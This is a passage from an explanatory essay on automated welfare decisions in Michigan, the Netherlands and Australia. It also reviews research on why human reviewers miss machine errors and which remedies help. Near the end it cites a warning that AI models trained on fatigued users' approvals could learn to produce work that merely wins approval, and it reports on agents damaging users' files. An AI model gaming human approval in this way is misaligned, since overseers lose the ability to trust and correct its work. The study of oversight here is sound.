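In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, including records from earlier years, and could then handle a fraud case from the first flag to the seizure of a tax refund. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked:

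1. MiDAS found a discrepancy and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, by post or through an online account.
2. The claimant had 14 days to answer by post or 10 days online. MiDAS treated silence as intentional fraud. It treated certain answers the same way, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.
3. MiDAS issued a finding, usually at night, and demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
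4. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted tax refunds. If these didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS could not determine whether a claimant had meant to mislead anyone. It could only apply the agency's decision rules, which the court called "logic trees". Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions.

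Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The next year, an examiner opened a fraud case because her former employer claimed she had quit voluntarily. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she had little reason to read by then, and she didn't answer it. In May 2015 MiDAS found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Although a person had opened the case, MiDAS based the finding on Cahoo's failure to answer. Agency staff who made findings themselves used the same logic trees as MiDAS, so their decisions could have the same fault.

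The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after federal officials and a lawsuit had challenged them. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings examined in an early review were wrong, a figure that became famous. That review covered only 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

The completed review gives a better estimate. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), a statement from the state's Talent Investment Agency, covers 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 decisions that a computer made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator handled after the computer started the case. In total, they reversed about 44,000 decisions, or 70%.

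Most of these people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The system had often calculated the overpayment correctly but had no sound basis for treating it as intentional. In other reversed cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, but the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits. This mistake was close to Robodebt's and had a similar origin. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to spread earnings evenly over the period if neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures.

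The agency refunded more than $20.8 million after the review. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement in a separate class action, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings that rest solely on discrepancies found by a computer.

A federal appeals court was less critical of the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023, republished by FindLaw). It noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had lost no ongoing payments. Each had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took any money. The court therefore held that two supervisors were immune from the claim, without deciding whether the notices were constitutional. Its reasoning shows that a right of appeal can matter a great deal in law even when few people use it.

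### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a model that gave benefit applications a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

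Families were harmed by officials' own decisions as well as by the model. A team set up to fight organised fraud investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to whole groups of their customers. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families who had lost their benefit because they used the same agency. Officials suspected the agency and treated its customers as suspects too.

Under a harsh recovery rule, the authority could reclaim an entire year's childcare benefit, even for a small mistake, if parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the cost. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000 and the parents should have paid €2,000. Parents who could prove payments of only €1,800 might have to return all €10,000. A proportional calculation would have reclaimed about €167.

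Officials were present throughout, and some objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards families in the group case and should compensate them, but her superiors didn't follow her advice. The courts didn't correct the tax authority either. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until it accepted in October 2019 that the law allowed a proportional calculation.

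A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

Carney notes that preventive rules, appeals and courts have all failed to deal adequately with automated welfare decisions in several countries. He cites the Dutch legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, whose explanations include secrecy about the systems and three factors that have little to do with software: political pressure to make benefits conditional, complicated appeal procedures and a lack of legal aid.

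### The Targeted Compliance Framework

In April 2022 Australia began cancelling benefits unlawfully through another automated system, and continued doing so for a year after the Royal Commission reported. The Targeted Compliance Framework applies to job seekers, who must attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks in return for income support. A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits and two assessments, they can enter the Penalty Zone. The first failure there costs them a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, so they lose four weeks' money and have to reapply. They leave the zone after three months of full compliance.

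Robodebt and MiDAS mostly ran in one direction, from a discrepancy to a debt. This framework is a closed loop, because the job seeker's response to one penalty helps determine the next. Until April 2022 its goal matched the law, under which officials *must* reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and officials also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

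Nobody changed the software after Parliament changed the law, so the control loop kept steering toward the old set point. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the process. An officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If not, the officer recorded a failure, and the system immediately cancelled the payment. The officer never considered whether cancellation was appropriate, and the system left no point at which to do so.

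The mistake began with a misunderstanding at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the policy. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment would do. Services Australia asked about the change from "must" to "may" and described a meeting as "critically important", but accepted DEWR's assurance that existing processes could stay the same.

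The Ombudsman doubted that routine checks by DEWR or Services Australia would have exposed the error. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, and Services Australia checked whether individual decisions complied with the law as staff understood it. Both agencies assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

Outside lawyers warned DEWR about the problem in September 2023 while advising it on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. It made no public announcement at the time and told the Ombudsman only in late November. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, more than a third came after the lawyers' warning.

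The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but on average only 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. By December 2025 DEWR had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people, averaging about A$1,440 each.

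These numbers are far smaller than Robodebt's, which makes the automation harder to justify. With only about 36 cancellations a month, and an officer already considering each person's excuse, asking the officer one more question would have taken little extra work. Some of the cancellations might still have gone ahead, but the law entitled all 964 people to have someone consider their circumstances.

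IT staff found in April 2020 that since 2018 the software had also been keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long, and in June 2021 they found a second, similar error. Together, the two errors affected 1,165 people. The repairs caused a third error, which imposed 99 incorrect penalties on 73 people. The consultancy Deloitte finished a review in June 2025 and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

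DEWR's secretary promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the framework's paused provisions would resume only when processes and software complied with the law. Two resumed on 26 October 2026, including cancellation for people who don't re-engage within four weeks of being told to, and DEWR expects to restart the rest in early 2027. The government has also announced A$44 million for the framework, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

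Welfare groups oppose the restart. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objects that the digital safeguards Parliament required in 2022 are still not in place, and that automatic suspensions continued throughout the pause. Economic Justice Australia, one of the groups it quotes, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman examined far fewer cases, 964, and has noted concerns about cancellations under another provision without ruling on them.

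### How much of the harm came from automation

None of these systems needed advanced AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and the district court described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The Dutch model learned from past cases, but it only selected people to examine, and an official made the decision. In Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee points out that automated decisions are older than AI and include systems that merely apply a formula written in law.

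Some researchers deny that technology was the main problem. Paul Henman, in a 2025 article cited by Carney, calls Robodebt "not a techno-failure" and blames a public service too eager to please ministers. The Royal Commission put more weight on the software. In a passage quoted by the Ombudsman, it called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm.

If officers had applied the same rules by hand, much of the Dutch scandal would still have happened, because the law as officials and judges read it required the harsh recoveries. Michigan's officers would still have followed logic trees that treated a failure to respond as fraud, and imposed penalties of up to four times the debt. The Australian and Michigan governments would also still have had a financial incentive to continue. Robodebt was a budget measure meant to save money. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew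 from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, as Michigan Public reported, and legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

But officers could not have applied Robodebt's rule to nearly as many people. At 20,000 checks a year, they would have covered about 80,000 cases in four years, roughly a tenth of the number of debts the scheme raised. Some officers would probably also have refused or complained. In Michigan, the consultants CSG treated such reluctance as a fault, advising the agency to "reverse the current Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh. The staff's hesitation is an example of the informal resistance that Kulveit and colleagues fear automation will remove.

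CSG suggested that MiDAS propose decisions for an examiner to review, with a manager's approval needed whenever the examiner disagreed. The agency instead used automation to bypass its examiners in most cases. CSG also wanted clearer questionnaires, but the agency adopted a form that no longer warned claimants that silence would lead to a fraud finding.

Michigan's review comes closest to measuring how much a human check helped. Reviewers reversed 85% of the findings made by computer alone and 44% of those that an investigator had handled. The comparison isn't a fair test, because the agency didn't assign cases at random and may have sent investigators the ones with stronger evidence. Even if the investigators' work explains the whole difference, almost half of their findings were still wrong. They worked under the same rules as the computer, on cases it had already labelled as possible fraud.

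Automation also made it easier to shift the burden of proof. An officer who must justify a debt has to gather evidence, which limits how many debts the agency can pursue. With software, the agency can presume a debt, send a letter, and leave the claimant to find the payslips that disprove it. Claimants who have moved house may never see the letter. Kristen Mendyk, another of the Michigan plaintiffs, said her questionnaires went to an old address. MiDAS issued its findings against her between eight in the evening and one in the morning, moving through the stages within seconds. The state later collected nearly $6,000 from her. She had a duty to update her address, and she admitted reporting the wrong wages, which she called an honest mistake.

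Once claimants carried the burden of proof, their complaints were almost the only sign that a decision was wrong, and complaints are very weak feedback. In Michigan, claimants resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, while another 62,784 cases went unappealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, an error rate estimated from appeals would have been only about 7%. When the state agency later examined the unappealed cases, it reversed about 70% of them. People who don't appeal may be ashamed, confused or unaware of the decision. If an agency treats the lack of an appeal as agreement, its decisions will look most accurate where claimants are least able to object.

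The Royal Commission recommended a body that could audit automated decisions for fairness and technical soundness without waiting for complaints. It also called for agencies to explain in plain language where they use automation and to let independent experts examine their business rules. Publishing the Robodebt rule would have exposed the problem quickly, because anyone who had worked for only part of a year could see what was wrong with averaging income across the year. Publishing the outdated cancellation rule might also have exposed its fault, if a lawyer had compared the rule with the amended law. Carney thinks Australia's reforms so far have restored ways for individuals to challenge decisions but have done too little about faults that affect everyone in a system.

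Automation does make such faults easier to repair. Because Robodebt had used one unlawful method throughout, the government could cancel every debt based on averaged income at once. MiDAS recorded which steps it had carried out, so reviewers could separate its findings from those that involved an investigator. Anton van den Hengel, a computer scientist, similarly told the Senate committee that a machine's bias is easier to measure and correct than a person's.

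When Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations compensated job seekers for unlawfully cancelling their income support, it expected those who wanted more than the immediate payment to find historical records of their losses. The Ombudsman found this unfair because the department had made the error and job seekers again had to supply the evidence.

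## Why human reviewers miss errors, and what helps them

Most of the A$44 million that Australia has announced for its welfare compliance system will pay for people to make decisions again. These people can prevent further unlawful cancellations only if they notice when the software is wrong. Experiments with pilots, radiologists, recruiters and programmers show that competent people often miss such errors, even with the evidence in front of them.

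### Following the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, despite evidence that it is wrong. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias produces errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. In the invented benefits agency, an officer makes an error of commission by approving a mistaken cut, and an error of omission by overlooking obvious fraud because the software gave the claimant a low score. In flight-simulator studies described in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, professional pilots made such errors about 55% of the time, although they had the information to catch the problem.

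Anchoring is a broader habit, in which a first number or suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. It affects reviewers who see the machine's answer before forming their own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right category for 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still classified only 46% of those scans correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

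That experiment can't show how many radiologists would have been right on their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses a cleaner measure from earlier research, the negative consultation, in which a person starts with the right answer and then switches to the machine's wrong one. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) used it in a study of 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI improved their estimates overall, but the rate of negative consultations was 7%.

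The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes reviewers miss more errors. The pathologists did not switch to wrong answers more often when they had to hurry, though their mistakes seemed to become larger. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that people anchored less on an AI's answer when they had more time. *Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that the effect depends on the task. Extra time probably helps most when reviewers can use it to look something up. For example, an officer can compare a claim with payslips in 15 minutes, but in one minute can only judge whether the software's answer looks plausible.

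### When errors are rare

Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by the same group traced the increase to people answering "yes" less readily, not to seeing less well.

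Suppose reviewers of an institution's decisions behaved in the same way. If half of the software's decisions were wrong, a reviewer would catch 46.5 errors in every 100 decisions and miss 3.5. If 1% were wrong, the reviewer would catch 0.7 and miss 0.3. Fewer errors get through with the better software, but the reviewer has to check about 143 decisions, on average, to catch one. At 15 minutes each, that is nearly 36 hours of work, and a manager who sees so few errors caught may allow less time for review.

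A run of good results can also quickly make people less vigilant. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed a check, and in two it contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero.

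Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

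Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers made alert by a scandal or a failed audit could lose that alertness after a handful of correct decisions.

### Losing the skill to check

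The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, then leave the operators to watch it and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, because something unusual has gone wrong. But the operators no longer get the routine practice that kept up their skill, and people are bad at watching a screen where almost nothing happens.

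Some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). After years of relying on automation, the pilots could still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. A reviewer in an office depends almost entirely on mental skills like these.

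Some evidence now suggests that using AI can erode people's skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall.

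Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. In the programming experiment, beginners in the language resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An agency that trains its new officers mainly to use the software may therefore be neglecting knowledge of the work itself, which seems to help more in catching errors.

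### Approval fatigue

AI agents add a newer problem, approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. Many agents ask for permission before running a command, opening a file or sending a message, and a long task can produce hundreds of requests. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the fatigue partly to users having to check that the agent acts safely while using it to get their own work done.

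*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid constant prompts. In 31, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. For instance, an agent might ask to run a short, routine-looking command that launches a script that could do anything. Because the paper analysed only reports of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

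Automatic approval is not always careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved actions automatically more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, which may be a sensible use of limited attention if they can stop the agent in time. More approval prompts are unlikely to help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that fatigue may make each additional prompt less effective, and that current systems often leave users to choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they can't inspect.

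### The hiring and lending experiment

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on professionals overseeing a biased AI. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, built the experiment in three stages.

They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up numbers, which stood in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.

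The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI to recommend applicants. The "generic" AI took account of gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI used only age, education, income and an interview score.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed each applicant's overall grade and a grade for each characteristic, so participants could see that the generic AI gave women lower grades for being women. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired got more sums right, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more.

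When the AI most strongly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than a coin toss would give. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, although the researchers had predicted that they would. They also gained almost nothing from the advice:

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: points repaid by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
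| Bankers: points repaid if they had always followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Recruiters: sums done by the applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Recruiters: sums done if they had always followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random. But the table probably exaggerates what they lost by ignoring the AI, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test its accuracy on.

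Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the generic AI, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained. Participants' own preferences affected their choices by about the same amount in all three groups.

The researchers have described the result in different ways. EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the project, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Both descriptions fit the 55%. But a reviewer who rejects half of the good advice and half of the bad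 is not separating one from the other, which is a more serious problem for oversight than either bias alone.

In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers gave some clues to the cause. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The experiment also gave participants only the data the AI had already used, whereas a recruiter who has met a candidate may know something the AI doesn't.

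### How often people accept wrong advice

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a larger experiment on a simpler task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence by more than 100 experts. In the experiment, 2,784 online workers in the United States each saw ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions and checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from them. The researchers randomly varied whether workers who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of workers could win a small bonus.

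Having to enter the right figure made workers reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they missed more errors but were no less accurate overall. The bonus and the first three figures had no clear effect. Fewer than half of the workers had given their views of AI in an earlier survey. Among those who had, sceptics were more accurate than enthusiasts, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures.

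The kind of error mattered much more than any of these conditions. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong row or year, but just 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as an emission. This is worrying for welfare offices, because averaging a claimant's annual income is a mistake of the last kind. The experiment can't show how much the AI's suggestions misled people, because nobody did the task without them.

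Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, members of the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of all trials, including those where the AI was right, and cadets did so in 3.9%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% and 8.3% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

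West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the study can't show that this caused the difference between them and the public. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure counts everyone who kept their first answer. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who already agreed with the AI, so it may greatly overstate how much the two groups distrusted it.

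Reviewers can also make a good system worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did worse on decisions than on creating content.

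These averages are now partly out of date. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that the loss does not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone. But AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, and the combination did badly where AI was the stronger of the two. According to the World Economic Forum, the best model correctly answered 39% of a set of doctoral-level science questions in late 2023 and about 94% in 2026, compared with about 65% for human experts. A reviewer of such a system adds most by catching the few errors that would do serious harm, which average accuracy measures poorly.

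### Reviewers at work

In practice, some reviewers rarely overrule the software they check. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could move a person to a different group. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), published by the digital rights organisation Panoptykon, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. This low rate doesn't prove that clerks missed errors, because the software may usually have been right. Clerks could also influence the result informally, because they entered the answers the software used to calculate the group. But lack of time, fear of a supervisor's reaction and a belief that the software was objective discouraged them from overriding it.

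At the American health insurer Cigna, the problem was more basic. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that software picked out claims where the treatment didn't match an approved list for the diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of medical review in total. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process sped up payment and applied only after patients had received treatment. No training in automation bias could have helped these doctors, because nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. (The same is true of reviewers who are forbidden to override.)

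Other reviewers do much better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused errors in some of the data behind the scores, so some scores were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves.

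*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) finds a similar pattern in research on AI that explains its advice. Experts working in their own field often show weaker automation bias than the volunteers in many laboratory experiments, or none, though the studies disagree. The radiologists are a clear exception, since they showed the bias on the kind of scans they read every day. This may be because they had only the image and the AI's suggestion, whereas the call screeners had a separate source of information. If so, letting an officer see payslips or telephone the claimant may protect against automation bias more than experience does.

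### Remedies that researchers have tested

One of the better-supported remedies is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs, one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that showed it only on request. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Some of the pathologists and aircraft spotters still switched from a right answer to a wrong one, though they had all given their own answer first. Deciding first also saves no time, because reviewers have to do the whole job themselves.

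A gentler version shows the reviewer arguments for each possible answer. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and help from an AI model that the participants knew was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not more accurate overall. In a second experiment, people searched online to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Telling officers to "do their own research" may therefore reassure them without making them more accurate.

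*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research showing that explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch. An officer can check an explanation such as "the employer reported £900 in March", while a list of factors and weights mostly makes the score look well founded. The generic AI's advice influenced the recruiters and bankers even though they could see its grades for gender and nationality, but the experiment had no comparison group without grades.

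Explanations can also draw attention to the risk of bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts decided whether to grant parole in fictional cases. They showed less sex and ethnic bias when they had an AI's advice and a display of how biased the AI might be than when they decided alone. But the researchers had made the advice even-handed across groups, and decisions were only marginally fairer with the display than with the advice alone.

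Another approach is for the AI to give no answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of hospital clinicians, found that this limits the harm from bad advice but increases false negatives, in which people miss a condition that is present. The clinicians may have taken the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an error of omission.

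Reviewers tend to miss errors that are rare, and planting extra errors addresses this. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare objects, and most failed. They had success with a short burst of practice in which the objects were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. The participants then stayed alert for a while after the objects became rare again.

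Planted errors also let an agency estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss, but only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose officers catch 82% of planted typing mistakes and find 12 real errors. The agency would estimate about 15 real errors in all. But if the real errors were misreadings of the rules, which people caught only 31% of the time in the emissions experiment, the true number would be nearer 39.

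Feedback on real work may help as well. Before the second round of the programming experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. No group went without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

Rotating people off a monitoring task is an old remedy for fading attention. In Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a clock hand for two hours and were asked to report its occasional double jumps. They noticed fewer jumps after the first half hour, but people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest showed no such decline. Office review is more varied than watching a clock hand, so half an hour is at best a starting point for setting the length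 of reviewers' shifts.

A flight simulator study supports having reviewers periodically work without the system. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people watched an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks, and they missed most of its failures. Some of them then had to monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes. When the automation came back, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. This shows that manual work can restore attention within a session, but not whether a day a month without the software would preserve an officer's skill over several years.

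### Proposals still to be tested

Mitchell and colleagues propose combining several such measures for people who oversee AI agents. Developers would add deliberate pauses at important points and build displays that help people catch up when they lose track of what the agent is doing. Organisations using the agents would train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them and preserve their skills. The proposals draw on research about automation in general, but the paper reports no test of them, singly or together, with people overseeing agents. The pauses could easily backfire if they come so often that people click through them without thinking.

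The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers train many AI models on people's reactions to their output. If tired users approve poor work and those approvals go into training, the next model may learn to produce work that tired users approve. Approval would then be a misleading measure, as repayment was for the benefits agency. The paper presents this as a possibility, not as something anyone has observed.

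The World Economic Forum essay suggests that institutions require overseers to practice regularly without the system, as pilots must, and to demonstrate that they can override it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidance on when to override, continuous monitoring of results, and feedback to decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases. Its experiment tested none of these measures, though participants had asked for the guidance and the feedback. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, goes further and would shift much of the burden from individual reviewers to the institution.

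A benefits agency could test most of these ideas on its own staff. It could randomly assign officers to see the software's score before or after recording their own decision, give half of each group weekly feedback, and plant the same realistic errors in everyone's caseload. After three months it would know how many errors officers caught under each arrangement, how many correct decisions they reversed, and how much longer claimants waited. The test would need to run for a year or more to show whether officers' skill was declining.

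## What makes human oversight meaningful rather than nominal

Human oversight is meaningful when a person can detect a wrong result and change it, and does so often enough to matter. If the person is formally responsible for the result but lacks the power, information, time or will to change it, the oversight is nominal. For example, a benefits agency could train its officers to catch every error planted to test them, but this would help no claimant if the officers had no power to change a decision. Philosophers and other researchers have tried to set out what meaningful oversight requires, and Australia's system for assessing older people's care needs is an unusually clear test of their accounts.

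### Tracking and tracing

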